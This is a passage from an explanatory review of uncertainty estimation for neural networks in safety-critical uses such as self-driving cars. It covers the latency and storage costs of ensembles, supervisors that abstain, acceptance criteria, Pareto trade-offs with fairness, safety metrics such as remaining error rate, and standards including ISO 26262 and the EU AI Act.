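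Sicking and colleagues also advise measuring the whole distribution of processing times, since rare slow runs can matter more than the average. If one run in 100 takes 40 ms instead of 20, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five members is slow is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. One slow run would bring the total for five members in sequence to at least 120 ms, over the 100 ms limit. At ten images per second, this would happen about once every two seconds.

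Running the members in parallel doesn't make slow runs rarer, because the system has to wait for the slowest member. Slow runs do less harm here, though, since the answer would still arrive after 40 ms. With twenty members, about 18% of answers would be late in this sense. Engineers could set a deadline and average the predictions that have arrived by then, but the uncertainty estimate would then depend partly on how busy the processor was.

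### Why few developers add an estimator

Weiss and Tonella observe that developers rarely use uncertainty estimators when they build neural networks into larger systems. They suggest this may be because some methods are complex and developers lack a convenient tool, though they did not survey developers to check.

Their own tool, Uncertainty-Wizard, extends Keras, a popular neural network library. At the time, the simplest way to build a network in Keras did not allow dropout after training. With the library's other methods, a developer had to choose between a network that always used dropout and one that never did, and switching meant creating a new copy. Uncertainty-Wizard can switch dropout on and off in the same network. It can also convert an existing network with at least one dropout layer. For ensembles, it saves each member to disk and trains or runs several in parallel.

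Weiss and Tonella used the tool to test whether an estimator could act as a supervisor, a component that decides when the network should abstain. They trained 153 networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and European traffic signs, and used eight existing networks for ImageNet, where they did not test ensembles.

They set the threshold by choosing what share of correct answers the supervisor could wrongly reject on ordinary images, for example 10%. They then measured the share of images accepted and the accuracy on those images. None of the supervisors they tested lowered accuracy, and most raised it substantially. For traffic signs, a single network was 81% accurate on all images. When a supervisor used the network's highest class probability as the confidence, accuracy rose to 97% on the 75% of images it accepted.

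The single network was 74% accurate on distorted digits. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms on ordinary digits, the supervisor accepted 48% of the distorted ones, and 96% of those answers were right. Out of 100 distorted images, it caught about 24 of the 26 mistakes but also rejected about 28 of the 74 correct answers. That is a false alarm rate of 38%, almost four times the rate the engineers had chosen. A car with this supervisor would be safer in bad weather but might stop far too often.

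Weiss and Tonella combined accuracy and acceptance, equally weighted, into one score and ranked 11 supervisors by it. The table gives the average rank of five of them, where 1 is best. The variation ratio is the share of predictions that disagree with the final answer.

| Network and measure of confidence | Digits | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, highest class probability | 3.33 | 9.67 | 2.42 | 5.14 |
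| Dropout, average probability | 5.33 | 7.17 | 6.58 | 6.36 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.67 | 5.78 |
| Ensemble, average probability | 7.00 | 2.50 | 9.00 | 6.17 |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 4.17 | 3.17 | 4.50 | 3.94 |

They conclude that ensembles generally performed best and that a single network is a good compromise when computing power is scarce. The ranks support the second conclusion more strongly than the first. Only one of the four measures they tried with ensembles, the variation ratio, ranked better overall than the single network's highest class probability, which needs no extra passes. The single network ranked best on traffic signs, the task closest to driving.

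The variation ratio also needs the most predictions. For most of the other measures, Weiss and Tonella found that about twenty dropout passes or ensemble members gave nearly the same accuracy as many more. With five members, the variation ratio can only take values such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so engineers can't set the threshold precisely. Even twenty members may be too few. In the earlier example, twenty full-size members would need 2,000 MB, eight times the storage limit, and running them in sequence would take 400 ms, four times the latency limit.

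## How engineers weigh the goals against one another

An estimator can produce excellent uncertainty estimates and still break a storage limit, or meet every technical limit and work badly for children. Engineers then have to decide which shortcoming to accept. Sicking and colleagues want them to state their demands before they choose an estimator, and propose a procedure with five steps:

1. Engineers collect the requirements, often in plain language, and describe the inputs on which the estimator has to work.
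2. They turn each quantitative requirement into an acceptance criterion that a test can check.
3. They choose an estimator that seems likely to meet the criteria.
4. They decide how thoroughly to test each criterion and what the tests should focus on.
5. They run the tests and combine the results into a verdict.

If tests fail or contradict one another, the engineers revise the tests or the estimator and repeat the later steps.

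### From a requirement to a test

In the first step, engineers usually find that the uncertainty estimator has to work on a wider range of inputs than the network does. A detector may only need to be accurate in daylight, but its uncertainty should still rise when the car enters a dark tunnel. The requirements also depend on how the estimates are used. If they are only recorded so that engineers can improve the system later, they only need to be right on average. If they can make the car brake, they have to be right in individual critical scenes, and a slight overestimate may be welcome as a safety margin.

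Sicking and colleagues sort the requirements into ten categories:

| Category | What engineers want from the estimator |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Uncertainty that matches the actual errors on average |
| Local calibration | Uncertainty that also matches them for particular inputs, such as critical scenes |
| Use in later decisions | Uncertainty that can trigger the right action, such as a safe stop |
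| Scientific support | Backing from theory and from many experiments |
| Attribution | A distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty |
| Large networks | A method that works with millions of parameters |
| Minimal overhead | Little extra computation and storage |
| Minimal trade-offs | Little damage to accuracy or other safety measures |
| Technical simplicity | Easy integration and maintenance |
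| Application-specific needs | For example, more uncertainty about partly hidden pedestrians |

Conflicts with fairness or interpretability fall under the category of minimal trade-offs. How much each category matters depends on the application, and some are stricter than others. Local calibration implies calibration on average, for example, but an estimator can support good decisions without being calibrated. If its estimates are always twice the true uncertainty, engineers can still use them to pick out the riskiest images.

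In the second step, each acceptance criterion specifies the test data, a measure of quality and a threshold. Suppose a car may overtake a cyclist only if it can keep a distance of one metre with high certainty. The test data must then include images with at least one cyclist, mostly close to the car and in towns.

The choice of measure determines which mistakes count most. With the NLL formula for a variance output, an error of 1 gives an NLL of 0.5 if the predicted variance is 1, 2.3 if it is 100, and 47.7 if it is 0.01. NLL therefore penalizes overconfidence far more than excessive caution, which may suit a safety application. ECE weights the two about equally, and a few extreme mistakes hardly affect it. Sicking and colleagues recommend using several measures, because a network optimized for one may perform poorly on whatever that measure leaves out.

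Engineers should set thresholds based on the needs of the whole system. For example, suppose a factory inspects products automatically, sends uncertain cases to a human inspector and allows fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave with a defect. If 1 product in 100 is defective, the inspection as a whole must miss fewer than 1% of the defects. If the network alone misses 5%, the uncertainty estimate has to flag more than four fifths of those misses, assuming the inspector catches every defect she is shown.

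The calculation is much harder for a car. Engineers have to trace the effect of one detector's errors through several other components to derive its threshold from a tolerable collision rate. They need extra assumptions at each stage, so the resulting number is partly a judgement, even though it looks precise.

Sicking and colleagues therefore suggest that experts from different fields write the criteria independently, so that one may notice what another missed. They also advise checking whether an estimator could meet a criterion without serving its purpose. For example, the detector that gave every object a confidence of 0.74 would pass any test based on ECE alone.

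The tests in the last two steps have four levels. Engineers first check technical basics, such as whether the outputs are valid numbers. They then measure average quality, examine critical subsets and single cases, and finally run any further tests the application needs, such as checking whether the uncertainty estimates are equally good for different groups of people. Hiding some test cases from the developers makes it harder to tune an estimator to the tests.

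Sicking and colleagues also advise keeping the original network, without the estimator, for comparison. Engineers can then see whether adding the estimator reduced accuracy. They could also compare each group's miss rates between the two networks. Without the original, they might blame the estimator for a weakness the network already had, or overlook one the estimator introduced.

### Limits, weights and the Pareto front

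Suppose engineers have built four versions of a pedestrian detector. The figures in this table are invented. The group gap is the difference between the miss rates for children and adults, in percentage points.

| Design | Accuracy | ECE | Group gap | Latency | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one network | 92% | 0.04 | 8 | 20 ms | 100 MB |
| B: five half-size networks | 94% | 0.02 | 9 | 50 ms | 250 MB |
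| C: one network with fairness training | 91% | 0.05 | 4 | 20 ms | 100 MB |
| D: like C, with five dropout passes | 90% | 0.05 | 5 | 100 ms | 100 MB |

Engineers can set a limit for every goal except one and then pick the design that does best on the remaining goal. With limits of 0.05 for ECE, 5 points for the gap, 100 ms and 250 MB, only C and D qualify, and C is more accurate. If the engineers relax the limit on the gap to 8 points, A becomes the best choice, and at 9 points B does. The choice depends heavily on the limit for the gap, so the engineers should be able to justify it.

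Engineers can also compare the designs by adding up weighted scores. They first have to put the columns on a common scale, for instance by giving the worst of the four designs 0 and the best 1 in each column. The table shows the totals for two sets of weights.

| Design | Equal weights | 30% accuracy, 30% ECE, 20% gap, 10% latency, 10% memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.66 |
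| C | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.26 |

With the second set of weights, B wins clearly, even though its gap is the largest and exceeds the 5-point limit by 4 points. This doesn't show in its total of 0.66, because high scores for accuracy and ECE make up for a zero on the gap. The scale is also a problem, because a design's score can depend on which other designs are compared. If the engineers dropped D, B would become the slowest design and its latency score would fall from 0.63 to 0, even though B itself had not changed.

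The third approach removes a design only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. C is more accurate than D, has a smaller gap and runs faster, and the two are equal on ECE and memory, so there is no reason to choose D. No design eliminates A, B or C in this way, so these three form the Pareto front.

The front shows what engineers give up by choosing one option over another, but it doesn't determine which is best. Moving from A to C halves the gap but lowers accuracy by one point and raises ECE by 0.01. The front also tends to grow as engineers add goals. For example, if they added performance in fog and D were the best of the four, D would be back on the front.

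These approaches work well together. Engineers can discard D, apply limits where a failure would be unacceptable, and use weights only to choose among the remaining designs. Sicking and colleagues allow for a strict verdict, which requires an estimator to meet every criterion, and a flexible one, which lets engineers weight the tests and accept an estimator that fails a few if they can justify it. The flexible version is easier to abuse, since engineers can adjust the weights until their preferred design wins.

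Engineers can also apply limits and weights during training. For regression, Panero and colleagues treat a limit on unfairness as equivalent to a weighted penalty for unfairness in the loss. This equivalence may not hold for neural networks, since Hu and colleagues found balanced solutions that no set of weights could reach.

A model can also exceed a limit on unfairness that its training was supposed to enforce. In simulations, Panero and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of the variation in predictions that came from sensitive attributes. Their models met the limit exactly at the best estimate of the parameters. But when they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters, the probability of exceeding the limit was above one half, and some plausible values of the share were 50% above the limit. Engineers who must keep the share below 0.10 may therefore need to aim for a lower value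 in training.

The exact limit does not always make a clear difference. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the uncertainty intervals for the parameters of a model with a limit of 0.2 overlapped with those of a model with a limit of 0.5, so the data could not clearly distinguish the two. On a larger dataset about law students, even models with neighbouring limits were distinguishable.

### Measuring performance against safe behaviour

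*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, uses two rates to measure how often a system acts on a confident mistake, which accuracy and ECE don't measure directly. Both rates assume that the system abstains and switches to a fallback when its confidence is below a threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the system is confident and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is confident and right.

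Raising the threshold lowers both rates. On CIFAR10, cutting the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% also cut the remaining accuracy rate from about 88% to 75%. Out of 100 images, the system would then act on 75 correct answers and two wrong ones. It would use the fallback for the other 23, of which it would have classified about ten incorrectly and about 13 correctly.

Engineers can make the trade-off explicit by setting the highest error rate they will tolerate, then looking for the uncertainty estimator that keeps the most correct answers. Henne and colleagues compared five methods this way on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and German traffic signs. Deep ensembles gave the best results on all three. The network's ordinary class probabilities did surprisingly well on traffic signs, but the other methods could reduce the remaining error further.

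Network size affected the methods differently. Learned confidence, which adds an output that predicts how reliable the answer is, worked considerably better in VGG16, a deep network, than in a simple six-layer one. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with different units switched off, did worse in VGG16, where the runs gave almost identical answers. Henne and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned many redundant paths to the same answer, so switching off some units made little difference. Ordinary class probabilities were also much worse calibrated in VGG16.

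If this explanation is right, spare capacity helped one estimator and made another less useful. That would also complicate the ranking, because learned confidence came second on CIFAR10 using VGG16, while most of the discussion of the other methods concerns the six-layer network.

Aravantinos and Schlicht argue in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that safety engineers don't need a continuous uncertainty value. Suppose two classifiers both recognize a pedestrian but output different uncertainties. Nobody knows the true uncertainty, so it is hard to say which classifier is better. But a fault either occurs or it doesn't, so engineers can measure the share of faults an estimator detects at a given threshold, which they call diagnostic coverage.

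Before they take any measurements, engineers have to list the faults that matter. "False negative" is too broad a category, because missing a pedestrian may be more dangerous than missing a bicycle. A more useful list would separate these two faults, as well as errors of less than 5° in an object's direction from errors of less than 10°.

Diagnostic coverage has to be paired with another measure, because a system that always abstains detects every fault. Weiss and Tonella's supervisor for distorted digits had a coverage of about 92%, but it also rejected 38% of the correct answers. The remaining accuracy rate would show this weakness, because it falls when a system rejects correct answers.

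### Evidence from several hundred models

Engineers who weigh many goals want to know which ones usually conflict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine properties of 326 publicly available image classifiers, all on ImageNet. These include accuracy, calibration error, three kinds of robustness, number of parameters and class balance. Class balance is high when a network is about equally accurate and equally confident for every class, and they treat it as a rough stand-in for fairness. But it compares classes of objects, such as dogs and cars, so it is weak evidence of how well a network works for different groups of people.

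Most of the properties improved together, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are only a few trade-offs. For example, accuracy and class balance were strongly correlated. Calibration was an exception, because more accurate models were not reliably better or worse calibrated. Hesse and colleagues describe a negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error, but they don't list accuracy among the properties with a statistically significant link to calibration error.

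These correlations can't show what happens when engineers change one network. Suppose a small network scores 80 for accuracy and 20 for robustness, and a large one scores 90 and 40. A training technique raises each network's robustness by 10 and lowers its accuracy by 2. The four results, before and after the technique, are (80, 20) and (78, 30) for the small network and (90, 40) and (88, 50) for the large one. Across these four, accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.79, even though the technique lowered accuracy and raised robustness both times. The correlation is positive because the large network scores higher than the small one on both measures.

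The real data showed a similar pattern. Across all 326 models, accuracy was positively correlated with robustness to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool the network). But when Hesse and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one respect, adversarial training, which prepares a network for such attacks, raised robustness and clearly lowered accuracy. The table shows the averages before and after three changes.

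| | Adversarial training | B-cos layers | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0033 → 0.0115 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| Class balance | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 → 86 | 37 → 36 | 152 → 275 |

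The B-cos results bear most directly on the claim about shared capacity. B-cos layers replace a network's ordinary linear operations and push the weights to align with the input, which makes the network easier to interpret. With these layers, calibration error more than tripled, although the number of parameters hardly changed. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the alignment limits what the network can express. This would reduce its capacity, in the sense of the range of functions it can compute, in a way that a parameter count would not show. The evidence is weaker for accuracy and class balance, where the differences are significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.2).

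Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, had much better class balance than the models they were compared with but far worse calibration, even though they had more parameters. They also learned from different data and classified the images without training on the ImageNet labels, so the comparison doesn't show that fairness and uncertainty estimation conflict.

More training data often helped several goals at once. Training 14 convolutional networks on a larger version of ImageNet raised average accuracy from 0.82 to 0.84 and reduced calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026, without changing the number of parameters.

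Hesse and colleagues rank the models by their QUBA score. To compute it, they measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average on each property, reverse the sign where lower is better, and take a weighted average across the properties. They fix the averages and standard deviations in advance, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, which avoids the problem with design D.

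| Model | QUBA score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Class balance | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 0.76 | 0.0021 | 0.75 | 25 |
| CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 | 0.76 | 0.0110 | 0.89 | 427 |

But a model with a high score can still have a serious weakness. Hiera-B-Plus ranked second of 326 models, although its calibration error is more than five times that of ConvNeXtV2-B, which ranked third. Its error is even higher than that of CLIP-L/14, whose calibration Hesse and colleagues single out as a weakness. ResNet-50 ranked 214th, although it has the lowest calibration error and the fewest parameters in the table. It might be the best of the five for engineers who have a tight memory limit and can tolerate lower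 accuracy.

A Pareto front does little to narrow the choice when there are many goals. For example, each of the top five models is better than each of the other four on at least one of the nine properties, so all five remain candidates.

The study leaves out explainability because how it is measured depends on the explanation method. Other conflicts are also poorly understood. *SoK* (2023) reviews how defences against one risk in machine learning can unintentionally make another worse, including risks to security and privacy. It sets out a framework for predicting these interactions, tests some of its predictions in experiments, and identifies interactions that nobody had yet measured.

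### Putting the estimator outside the network

Engineers can avoid some of these conflicts by placing the uncertainty estimator outside the main network. This may be their only option if the model is finished or closed, or if the system must stay compatible with an older version. They then only have to weigh the quality of the estimate against the resources it requires.

*Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, describes a larger version of this idea for self-driving cars. The car has two separate paths for perceiving its surroundings. One uses neural networks and performs well, and the other uses classical methods and supports only basic manoeuvres, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. A manager outside both paths combines the networks' uncertainty estimates with other monitoring and sensor data, and switches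 to the basic path when the networks seem unreliable.

An outside monitor can use information that the network never had. For example, radar might reveal an obstacle that the camera cannot see in fog. Such a monitor also partly addresses a weakness of uncertainty methods. In tests by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, no method could reject all the unfamiliar images without greatly reducing performance on familiar ones.

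The separation has drawbacks. As with frozen features, the estimator can't recover information that the network has discarded. Sicking and colleagues add that no test can use the internal values of a closed network. A second path also takes extra work to build and test, and if the manager switches too readily, the car will often stop on the hard shoulder.

### Standards, law and practice

Official documents acknowledge trade-offs but mostly leave engineers to resolve them. Panero and colleagues report that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that interpretability can conflict with privacy, and that techniques to protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. They also observe that the legal frameworks accept that ruling out unfair outputs entirely would make models less useful.

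Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, including many used in hiring. It sets no general numerical threshold, so developers have to justify their own. Sicking and colleagues expected such rules to apply from about 2025 and suggested that their procedure could help with the documentation. An amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

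ISO 26262 is the long-established safety standard for road vehicles. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that its process starts with hazards to the whole vehicle. Engineers derive safety goals from these hazards and give each goal an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most rigour. They set requirements for a single component, such as a neural network, only later. On this view, no technique can make a network safe by itself, because safety is a property of the whole system. Whether a detector's error rate is acceptable may depend on how well other parts of the car catch its mistakes.

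ISO 26262 lists typical faults for hardware. In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht thought a standard was unlikely to do the same for neural networks soon, and they advised developers to work out their own lists. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

There is less evidence on how teams settle conflicts in practice. Sicking and colleagues cite a 2019 survey on fairness in which Holstein and colleagues found that product teams lacked both high-quality datasets and tools for tracking down unfair behaviour. A team without these could not fill in the group-gap column of the four-design table. In the remaining columns, A matches or beats C, with better accuracy and ECE, so the team would discard C even though it has the smallest gap.
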